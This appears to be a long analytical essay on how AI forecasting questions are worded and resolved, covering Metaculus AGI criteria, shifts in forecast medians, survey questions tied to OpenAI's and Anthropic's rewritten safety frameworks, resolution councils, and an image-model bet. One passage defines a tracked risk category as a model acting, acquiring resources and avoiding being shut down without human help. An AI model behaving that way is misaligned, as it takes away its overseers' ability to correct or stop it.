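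Commercial chatbots also have habits that give them away. A judge can ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon and see whether the chatbot stiffly refuses. Chatbots can also show that they know too much. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, observed that giving an exact figure for the population of Norway doesn't sound very human. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* suggests that fine-tuning, or even a good prompt, could fix this second problem fairly easily. But someone would still have to do that work, and AI companies gain little from building a model that hides how much it knows.

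A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed with 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60%. It was still unresolved in December 2024, and public copies of the page don't show how it resolved.

### Winograd sentences and SAT pages

A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The cup fell off the shelf because it was crooked", "it" refers to the shelf. If "crooked" is replaced with "top-heavy", "it" refers to the cup. People barely notice the ambiguity, and the test's designers hoped that a machine would need to understand the sentence to answer correctly.

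According to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the challenge was meant to defeat systems that relied on statistics from large collections of text, but such statistics worked far better on the existing test questions than anyone had expected. A high score therefore meets this condition as written but is weaker evidence of understanding than the question's author probably hoped in 2020.

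An earlier Metaculus question on the same test, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, asked whether there would be significant progress. 72 forecasters put the chance at 33%, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The AGI question is better drafted, because it sets a threshold of 90% and names Winogrande as a suitable dataset. But it also allows any "comparable" dataset on which people score at least 90%, so a judge would still have to decide which result counts if a system passed on one dataset and failed on another.

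By February 2026, some observers thought that AI had met every condition except the game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, the question requires a single model to meet all the conditions. This may not matter much for the Winograd and SAT tests, since newer models can usually match their predecessors on language and mathematics. It may matter more for the Turing test, because a later model trained to sound like an assistant could easily be worse at passing for a person.

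The SAT condition is more awkward because, in the 2023 copy of the criteria, it requires the system to have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Developers rarely publish a full list of the text they train leading models on, so an outsider can't check. That text is also so extensive that it very likely includes more than ten SAT exams.

One proposed solution is to use an SAT exam written after the model's training data ends. This would test mathematical ability more fairly, but the criteria specify an exam from about 2015 to 2020. One commenter wrote that, if they had forecast a late date, they would be very upset to see their forecast fail because Metaculus had changed the ten-exam limit. At least one later quotation of the criteria omits the limit, possibly because the question was edited or because someone shortened the text.

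### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. The 100-hour limit excludes systems that need the equivalent of years of play to master the game.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay from early 2025, says the Metaculus question had seemed resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared. But the question requires one system with both GPT-3's ability to produce text and Agent57's ability to play Atari games. The essay is about Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen. Operator struggled with spatial relationships, which was a serious handicap in a game about jumping between platforms.

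In September 2026, OpenAI's Astra model played Montezuma's Revenge, but the person who ran it doubted that the run met the question's detailed criteria. Almost any run of this kind is open to doubt under the question's wording. The system has to *learn* the game from "visual inputs and standard controls", and a language model may have read a complete walkthrough before it starts playing. A harness that describes the screen in text, or reloads a saved position after each death, would also depart from the wording.

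Speed is another difficulty. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through all of Portal, a 3D puzzle game. Over 24 hours, the model made 3,336 tool calls (requests to other software), an average of one every 26 seconds, at a headline cost of $571.18.

A model that slow can't time a jump in an Atari game unless the harness pauses the game or the model writes a small program to press the buttons. Pausing is probably acceptable, since the criteria refer to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that only time inside the game counts. Writing a program is harder to judge, because it could be seen as a single system using a tool or as a language model handing the task to a specialist, which the "unified" clause was meant to exclude. The Portal run makes it unlikely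 that playing games is still the main obstacle, but it doesn't settle how a judge would treat the Atari condition.

### Who decides, and which date counts

The older question can resolve in two ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the conditions, or the system's developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them. So a company could resolve the question with a convincing announcement, without anyone running the four tests together, though companies have little reason to make such an announcement.

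If people dispute whether a system qualifies, a committee of three decides by majority vote. Its members are the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses "in good faith", so the author needs only one of the experts to agree. The question is due to stay open until 1 January 2200, but the criteria don't say who replaces the author if that person is no longer available.

The question resolves to the first date on which a public report described the system "and its capabilities", regardless of when the committee rules. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 along with its exam results, an enthusiast shows in November that it can finish the Atari game, and the committee accepts it in 2029. November 2027 seems the most natural answer, because the public had not seen all the required abilities before then, but someone could argue for March.

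Forecasters therefore have a reason to keep some probability on past dates, and the absence of a ruling is only weak evidence that no system has met the criteria.

### The stricter question

Barnett's question also has four conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them for a market that follows the same rules. The conditions are tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, which is a higher standard than the older question's standard of what a typical graduate can do.

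The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and try to identify the machine. The AI needs to pass only once, provided Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed, so this version avoids the older question's problem with the word "reliably".

For robotics, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It may use whatever robotic hardware is appropriate. Again, one demonstration is enough.

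The knowledge test is a large set of questions compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The system needs an average of 90% across all subjects and at least 75% in each. If the official answers for a single subject contained enough mistakes, a system with perfect knowledge could score below 75% in that subject and fail to meet the Metaculus question's criteria.

For coding, the system must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark. Only its first answer to each problem counts, and the criteria explicitly rule out generating many answers and picking the best.

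The committee has more power here than in the older question because it can resolve the question by majority vote, without waiting for a demonstration, a developer's statement or a dispute. The backdating rule is the same.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues in its review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that this definition is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do remote office jobs or help with scientific research long before it could build the car. It is too lax because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project or have an original scientific idea. The review concludes that an AI could easily satisfy the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both criticisms seem right, and a reader can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few years, because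 the two errors shift the date in opposite directions.

The wording also only partly determines the forecast. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters (people with exceptional records on political questions) considered the same definition in 2022 and gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, a forecasting group called Samotsvety, which had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The 2022 forecasts predate ChatGPT, so some of the 18-year gap reflects new information, but the rest presumably comes from differences between the two groups.

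### How the medians moved

In early 2020, the median forecast for the older question was around 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* later reported that the median had fallen by about 25 years, to January 2026. In May 2023, the community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the conditions by July 2024, which the Loebner essay described as hard to imagine. Both dates have passed without a ruling on the question.

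The table shows the medians since then. The middle half is the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Date of record | Older question, median | Older question, middle half | Stricter question, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | – |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 10 January 2026 to 19 May 2030 | – |
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | 12 March 2026 to March 2031 | October 2033 |
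| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | – | 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 |
| 26 July or 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 8 November 2030 |

The median date for the older question moved about two years later between Metaculus's records of February 2025 and June 2026. Some of that shift is automatic as dates pass without the event, so it may overstate any loss of confidence in AI among forecasters.

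The September 2025 figures on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much the passage of time alone would move the median. If probability was spread evenly between the published percentiles, about 34% of it fell before 20 June 2026. Removing that part and rescaling the rest moves the median to about May 2029. This is probably somewhat too late, since forecasters usually give nearer dates more weight than an even spread does, so late 2028 is also plausible. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. On this estimate, forecasters had come to expect general AI slightly sooner than the passage of time alone would suggest.

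The date of the table's last row is uncertain. The saved copy of the Metaculus page is marked 26 October 2026, but a search index gives 26 July. October seems more likely because the number of comments on the older question rose by 52 in the eight months before 20 June 2026, then by another 65 before the last record. An increase of 65 is more plausible over four busy months than over five weeks, though a major model release could have caused a burst of discussion.

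The record's date matters because the 25th percentile was 23 September 2026. Slightly more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed if the record is from October, and less than a quarter if it is from July. Assuming the record is from October and no earlier system will turn out to have qualified, the same correction moves the median from September 2027 to the second half of 2028. Forecasters who expect a backdated ruling would reject the second assumption.

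Even without a correction, the two questions' medians have moved closer together, from five years and eight months apart at the end of October 2025 to three years and two months apart in the last record. Most of the narrowing came from the stricter question. After June 2026, its median moved earlier by more than two years.

### Do forecasters read the criteria?

Critics of these forecasts say that many forecasters are predicting their own idea of "AGI" and ignoring the four tests. One critic called the medians highly unreasonable given the criteria, singling out the Turing test and the limit on SAT training data. A similar comment was that forecasters who expect the milestone to come from something other than a language model should react less when companies release new language models.

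Others reply that regular Metaculus users are familiar with the difference between a question's wording and its intent, and that their scores depend on noticing it. Some traders do read the details. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, and one trader bet on No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. The price was 29% at one point. However, that market depended on whether industry experts would agree that the milestone had been reached, and another trader refused to bet on the grounds that industry experts are biased.

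A related question provides some evidence for the critics. In October 2025, Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029. The older AGI question requires a test that the administrators also describe as adversarial and informed, plus three other achievements, yet its median was 19 months earlier. The two medians don't strictly contradict each other, since a "long" test may be harder than a 25-minute one, and only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,700 for the other. But the gap is what one would expect if many of the 1,700 had an easier conversation in mind.

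The gap between the forecasts on the two AGI questions shows that forecasters distinguish between them, but not that they read past the titles, because the word "weakly" in one title would be enough to produce a gap.

A forecaster who has read every word of the question can also predict an early date, even the same date as someone who read only the title. They might think that no company will ever prove how many SAT exams were in its model's training data, but that two out of three committee members will eventually treat the requirement as met.

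## Forecasts tied to company safety frameworks that were later rewritten

Several AI companies publish a safety framework, a document listing dangerous abilities a model might have and what the company will do if a model has them. The companies rate their own models against these frameworks, and forecasters try to predict the ratings. Each company defines its own ratings, announces the results and can change the definitions whenever it likes. OpenAI changed its definitions in April 2025, while four questions in a public survey depended on the old ones.

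### The survey and the framework behind it

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. People were arguing about whether AI progress had hit a wall, and the organisers wanted to record what forecasters expected before the results came in. Every question was optional. The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

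Four of the questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and model autonomy, roughly the ability, without human help, to act, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, before and after adding safeguards. The survey used the ratings from before safeguards were added, called "pre-mitigation" scores. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a model one level above o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, by the end of 2025.

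Each level had its own definition, and neighbouring levels could be far apart. In the text of Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI*, a model was Low on autonomy if it could take single actions when told to. It was Medium if it could either complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or finishing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr, or carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small repository. A model was High on CBRN if it enabled either an expert to develop a novel threat or anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat.

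The two published accounts of the survey disagree about o1-preview's starting levels. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists it as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists it as Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. Epoch AI is right, since OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium on CBRN and persuasion and Low on cybersecurity and autonomy. The survey's question about whether a model would reach Medium on cybersecurity would also have been pointless if o1-preview had already done so.

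| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Category after April 2025 | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Medium or higher | Low | 60% | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Model autonomy, Medium or higher | Low | 65% | AI self-improvement | Yes |
| CBRN, High or higher | Medium | 30% | Biological and chemical | Yes |
| Persuasion, High or higher | Medium | 40% | None | No ruling |

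### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer tracked categories, and neither is persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Self-improvement replaced model autonomy, but the two only partly overlap, since a model could be very good at AI research and still be unable to acquire money or servers for itself.

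OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept only High and Critical. If it had made all these changes in early January, before rating another model, none of the survey's four questions would have had the kind of score its wording required. Their risks of failing were therefore not independent, because a single decision by OpenAI could make all four fail.

### Two questions that resolved in time

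The autonomy question resolved first. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rates the model, before safeguards, as Medium on persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and Low on cybersecurity. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, so respondents made their forecasts before OpenAI published the rating. The full version of o1, released during the survey, was still rated Low on autonomy.

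One piece of evidence seems to contradict this. Metaculus hosted copies of the four questions under nearly identical titles, beginning with *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). A search index gives a date of 23 December 2024 for the page that shows the autonomy question resolved as Yes. If that date were right, the question would already have been resolved throughout the survey's last four weeks.

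The index's December date for this page is almost certainly wrong. The index gives the same date for Metaculus's persuasion page, which shows a forecast of 52% from 11 people. But on 22 January, that question had only eight forecasters and a forecast of 40%. The 22 February listing in Metaculus's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows 52%, 11 forecasters and a rise of 12 points in the previous week. Both pages must come from February, after o3-mini's release.

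The seven people who forecast the autonomy question on Metaculus were right, but their combined forecast earned only 7.9 points out of a possible 100. Even a perfect forecaster would have earned only about 15, because o3-mini came out 58 days into a question due to run for 392, and Metaculus counts the remaining days as zeros. If Metaculus used the release date, a steady forecast of about 72%, not far from the survey's 65%, would have earned 7.9 points.

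Cybersecurity took a few weeks longer. Binksmith and colleagues attribute the Yes to deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI rated it Medium in late February. On 22 February the Metaculus copy was still open at 85%, and Metaculus later resolved it as Yes. A second copy, with the same wording, belonged to a Metaculus community run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Metaculus still showed that copy as open in June 2026, with ten forecasters at 90%. Anyone collecting forecasts automatically would have picked up that 90% as a current forecast, even though the event had happened in February 2025.

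Deep research got its rating less than two months before OpenAI abolished the Medium level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was still preparing for the possibility that its next models would reach High on cybersecurity. So without the February rating, the organisers would probably have had no official score to use at the end of the year.

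By September 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since the Low rating of late 2024, but the two ratings use different definitions, so they can't be compared directly.

### Persuasion

The survey's median forecast on the persuasion question was 40%, and the small group of Metaculus forecasters had gone above 50% two months before OpenAI removed the category. In May 2025 the organisers announced they would resolve the question as Ambiguous, and the final results list it as N/A.

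If respondents expected an unclear outcome to go unscored, their 40% estimate was conditional on OpenAI continuing to rate persuasion. The framework was a beta version, so there was a real chance that OpenAI would stop.

### How CBRN went from Ambiguous to Yes

In the same May announcement, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would resolve as Ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked these risks differently. No model had reached High by then. OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, fell short of High in all three new categories.

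The final results nevertheless count CBRN as a Yes. AI Futures Project disclosed that Eli Lifland, one of the three people who wrote the May announcement, was also in charge of the survey's resolutions. Lifland had made forecasts too, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

Epoch AI's published explanation is brief and appears in a passage about why forecasters had guessed too low. Epoch AI quotes the old definition of High, accepts that models probably hadn't enabled "truly novel" threats, and argues that they had met the definition's other alternative, which concerns people with basic training. It says that GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, "seems to have met this bar". The write-up doesn't explain the change of plan since May, though it links to the survey site for the detailed reasoning.

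GPT-5.2 is an odd model to choose. Axios reports that OpenAI had already rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, High for biological risk. If a High rating under the new framework counts, the question was settled five months before GPT-5.2 was released.

The argument for counting it is fairly strong. A model could meet the old definition by satisfying either of two alternatives. The new High keeps the one about novices, which a model meets by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Helping experts with dangerous novel threats moved up to Critical. OpenAI had also been reading the old definition this way before the rewrite. Binksmith and colleagues quote deep research's system card, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and added that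 such help would cross the High threshold.

Although OpenAI stopped tracking radiological and nuclear threats, the question can still resolve Yes, because a biological threat is still a CBRN threat. The change would have made a No harder to justify, because a model might have been dangerous only in one of the areas that OpenAI no longer tracked.

The word "reported" is a problem because respondents were predicting whether OpenAI would report a pre-mitigation CBRN score of High or above, and after April the company had no such score to report. Saying that GPT-5.2 met the old definition replaces OpenAI's rating with someone else's assessment of the model. Even the ChatGPT Agent rating was less definite than it sounds, because OpenAI treated the agent as High as a precaution and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.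 A forecaster who had said 10% could reasonably object to getting a worse score because of a precautionary rating.

The timing of the CBRN change is also awkward, because the organisers dropped the announced ruling after the evidence for a Yes had appeared. By contrast, they fixed their question on AI company revenues in May, long before they knew the year-end total. One of the companies, xAI, had acquired the social network X, so they announced that they would estimate xAI's AI revenue separately.

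Suppose the organisers would have kept to Ambiguous if no model had reached High by December. Then the question could not have resolved No, and the best forecast would have been 100% regardless of the risk. Nothing suggests that they intended this, and they might well have been equally willing to rule No, but announcing a rule in advance would have removed the doubt.

Yes is probably the better answer to what readers of the survey wanted to know. Ambiguous fits the question's wording better.

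With so few questions, the decision to count CBRN as a Yes has a large effect on the forecasters' measured accuracy. The median forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.16 on cybersecurity and 0.12 on autonomy, an average of 0.14. Adding CBRN as a Yes adds a score of 0.49 and raises the average to 0.26. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the median forecaster did either clearly better than that on OpenAI's risk levels or very slightly worse, depending on a ruling that the organisers had once planned to make differently.

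Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated CBRN risks, and the forecasters' written reasons partly support this. Many focused on whether a model could help create a novel threat, which was only one of two ways to meet the definition, and they didn't expect models to help novices much either. Epoch AI also suspects that some overestimated OpenAI's incentive to under-report. But the 30% forecast by itself shows very little, because it was for a single event.

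The Metaculus copy of the CBRN question was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2026 but still had no ruling in July 2026. Its forecast had risen from 27% in January 2025 to 40% that July. Romeo Dean, another of the three people behind the May announcement, moderated the Metaculus community that hosted the question. The same wording and facts have therefore produced an announced Ambiguous, a published Yes and an overdue question.

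A question written for the new framework can also go wrong if nobody is monitoring it. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025 and used the new biological and chemical levels. ChatGPT Agent received its High rating that month, but in October the page still showed a forecast of 14 April 2026 for the first High rating, based on a single forecaster.

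### The o3 announcement

On 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened and before OpenAI rewrote its safety framework, the company announced the reasoning model o3. The previous best score on FrontierMath was 2%. The survey's organisers recorded o3's score as 24% but marked it as unconfirmed because they weren't sure how much the model had cost to run.

This score was higher than the median forecast so far for the best score at the end of 2025. The question hadn't resolved, since a later model could still score higher. But the best score can't go down, so if o3's score counted, any forecast below 24% was already wrong with more than a year to go.

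Later respondents could see the new score, and they gave much higher forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median after it was about 10 points above, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median was 40%, much closer to the result than either group's median, partly because about two thirds of the forecasters on the leaderboard had answered after the announcement. If AI Digest had publicized the survey more in its first week, the combined median might have been far off even if every forecaster had held the same beliefs.

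Some forecasters seem to have raised their estimates too far after the announcement. In February 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus's copy of the question expected a best score of 65.7%. Epoch AI's write-up describes slight over-updating on o3 as a common mistake, and its author admits making it too. The 24% was based on OpenAI's own testing, while the final result came from Epoch AI's, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

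Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, registered predictions on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced. Cotra overestimated progress on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath but still finished third overall. Most other early respondents did less well against those who forecast after the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project came 41st out of 413, but eighth among the 138 who forecast before o3. Of the 40 people ahead of Kokotajlo, 33 (83%) forecast after o3, although late respondents made up only 67% of the field. Ranking the two groups separately is therefore a fairer measure of skill.

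The organisers had also updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened. Early and late respondents therefore saw different scores, and they might also have read different news.

### Anthropic's "CBRN level 4"

A similar problem is developing around Anthropic's framework. The Metaculus question *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns "CBRN risk level 4". It opened on 25 June 2025 and can stay open until 2036. In a copy from 2025, the estimate from three forecasters was October 2027.

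Level 4 was then the higher of two CBRN thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic restructured the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, and the thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, have descriptive names instead of numbers (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The closest to level 4 is "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". The background text of Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* still includes the old definition, so the two can be compared.

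| | CBRN-4, mid-2025 | Novel chemical/biological weapons, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Novel chemical and biological weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
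| What the model contributes | A substantial boost, such as designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or lowering technical barriers | A working substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |

A model that reached OpenAI's new High threshold would normally have reached the old one too, because the new definition fell largely inside the old. Anthropic's old and new definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. A model that helped a government produce a known nerve agent much faster might have reached the old level 4, but it wouldn't meet the new threshold, which is about novel weapons. A model that let a private team do without a leading specialist could cross the new threshold while adding little to a state programme that already employs such specialists.

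The lower threshold changed much less. Level 3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The current version has almost the same wording but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An administrator could apply a question about level 3 to the new policy without much trouble.

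For level 4, Metaculus would by default look for a functional equivalent, and the "novel" threshold is the obvious candidate. Forecasters are used to approximate matches like this. *AI and Biological Risk*, a set of forecasts about dangerous capabilities, pairs OpenAI's High with Anthropic's level 3 and OpenAI's Critical with level 4. But a match that is acceptable in an essay may be too loose for resolving a question, and the resolution date could depend on it. Someone forecasting the Metaculus question now has to estimate both when a model will cross the new threshold and whether the administrators will accept that threshold as "level 4".

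They also have to decide what would count as a report. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed level 3. If Anthropic made a similar statement about the higher threshold, it would not be reporting that a model had "reached or surpassed" it. The current policy adds to the uncertainty, since Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

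Anthropic will probably rewrite the policy again. It calls the policy a "living document", and the changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Five of them took effect after the Metaculus question opened, and the question has more than nine years left.

The Manifold market on "ASL-4" is in a worse position because Anthropic may never announce that a model is ASL-4, however capable its models become. An ASL, or AI Safety Level, was originally a class of models together with the protections they required. The new policy still refers to ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic now bases its industry-wide recommendations on arguments that a system is safe rather than on the levels. The market is also so thinly traded that its prices have been inconsistent. At one point they gave a 50% chance before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half, although the chance can't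 fall with a later deadline.

Some question writers plan for changes at the company. One Manifold market, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3 qualifies because of*, tied its criteria to version 1.0 of Anthropic's levels. It had a clause resolving the market as N/A if Anthropic shut down, permanently stopped developing AI or adopted a policy against disclosing the information. Anthropic instead reorganised its risk categories, which the clause didn't cover. In May 2025, an amendment to the market's criteria matched the old "autonomy" category to newer thresholds for AI research and software engineering.

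AI Digest's survey for 2026 has a more useful clause in its question about OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test that OpenAI runs on its own models. Under the rules reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the tasks, and the question resolves as Ambiguous if the company publishes no results that year. With a similar clause in 2024, the CBRN question would have used the new biological and chemical category, the persuasion question would have resolved as Ambiguous, and respondents would have known both rules before forecasting.

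## Named judges: councils, question authors and parties to a bet

When AI Digest's organisers decided that GPT-5.2 met OpenAI's old CBRN definition, they were acting as judges without having said beforehand how they would judge. Some questions name the person or group who will decide from the start, usually because people care about a capability for which nobody publishes a score, such as organising a wedding.

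The alternative is to ask narrower questions. Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that would be great to have answered but struggles to pass the *clairvoyance test*, because even someone who could see the future might be unable to say whether it had come true. The guidelines suggest asking several specific, testable questions instead. That works if the specific questions together capture the general one, which the four tests in Metaculus's AGI questions arguably don't. A judge can look at what happened and apply the idea the author had in mind, but then forecasters have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology.

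### A council for questions that no test would settle

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a small forecasting organisation called Parallel Forecast, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to supply expert judges to any forecasting project that asked for them.

Their best example of why this might be necessary is the board game Othello. Suppose someone in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 a program would become superhuman at Othello purely by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go that way, would very plausibly have been enough. But nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello player, so strictly the prediction was wrong. To score well on such a question, a forecaster has to guess which projects researchers will find worth their time. The council could instead rule on whether, with more than 95% confidence, someone *could* have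 built the program with 2020 technology and a stated budget.

The council would also compare results across benchmarks when researchers had switched from one to another, and rule on terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge". Some of its questions could be answered only with an opinion, such as how plausible a research programme would seem to a given evaluator in three years. For these, Lagerros and Goldhaber wanted evaluators whose opinions were harder to forecast than the underlying facts, so that forecasters would spend their effort on the facts.

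The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was to have at least five members, and possibly 20 later. They would come from different organisations and subfields, and all would have a technical background in AI at the level of a PhD student or above. Each member would spend roughly five to nine hours on each batch of questions, in return for a symbolic fee. A majority vote would settle yes-or-no questions. Members wouldn't have to justify their votes, but the verdicts would go into a public dictionary to guide later cases. On its request form, the council also asked for the exact wording of each task and said that forecasters should know that wording too.

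The council started as a beta, with a first round of about a year, and it doesn't seem to have become permanent. In 2023, people drafting AI questions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy were still using "resolution council" as a placeholder, in case somebody could find a council willing to do the work. The time required may be part of the reason, since the questions that most need a council also take experts the longest to settle.

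### Disputed rulings on Metaculus

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve the site's public questions. Under its guidelines, writers should not give that authority to question authors or other users. The older AGI question is an exception, because its author sits on the committee that settles disputes. The guidelines also exclude most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is enough time to check a leaderboard but not to judge the quality of a short film.

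Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks may be among the top 1% by impact. A council can be a single person. The resolution criteria name the members in advance, though Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. Members choose the resolution that best fits the question, but they don't hear appeals.

A forecaster who disagrees with a ruling must appeal to the administrators. They can re-resolve a question if the first ruling was wrong given the information available at the time, but they require stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This rule is sensible because it discourages forecasters from keeping quiet about an ambiguity they noticed and complaining only after they lose. The same team still makes the ruling and decides whether to change it, so the process isn't independent.

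Forecasters often join these arguments. In its *Community Guidelines*, Metaculus asks them to disclose a possible conflict of interest, for instance by saying how many points they stand to win. Disclosure gives administrators reason to check an argument more carefully, though the argument may still be right.

### The bet on image models

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would master "image compositionality" within three years. The image model DALL-E 2, which had just come out, could draw all the objects in a complicated description but often combined them wrongly. For example, it might put the lipstick on an astronaut when the description called for a fox in lipstick. Vitor thought truly solving this problem was as hard as general AI.

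According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the two agreed on five pictures:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library whose shoulder supports a raven with a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- in 3D, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
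- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would get ten attempts at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If he and his opponent disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. The two bettors later agreed to allow robots in place of people because some models refused to draw humans.

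Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, citing images from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the pictures still weren't right. Edwin Chen, of the data-labelling company Surge AI, then showed the images to professional labellers, who accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

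| Date of images | Model | Grader | Pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

So AI "won" in September 2022, December 2024 or June 2025, depending on who was judging. The difference between the second and third rows of the table is not due to any new technology.

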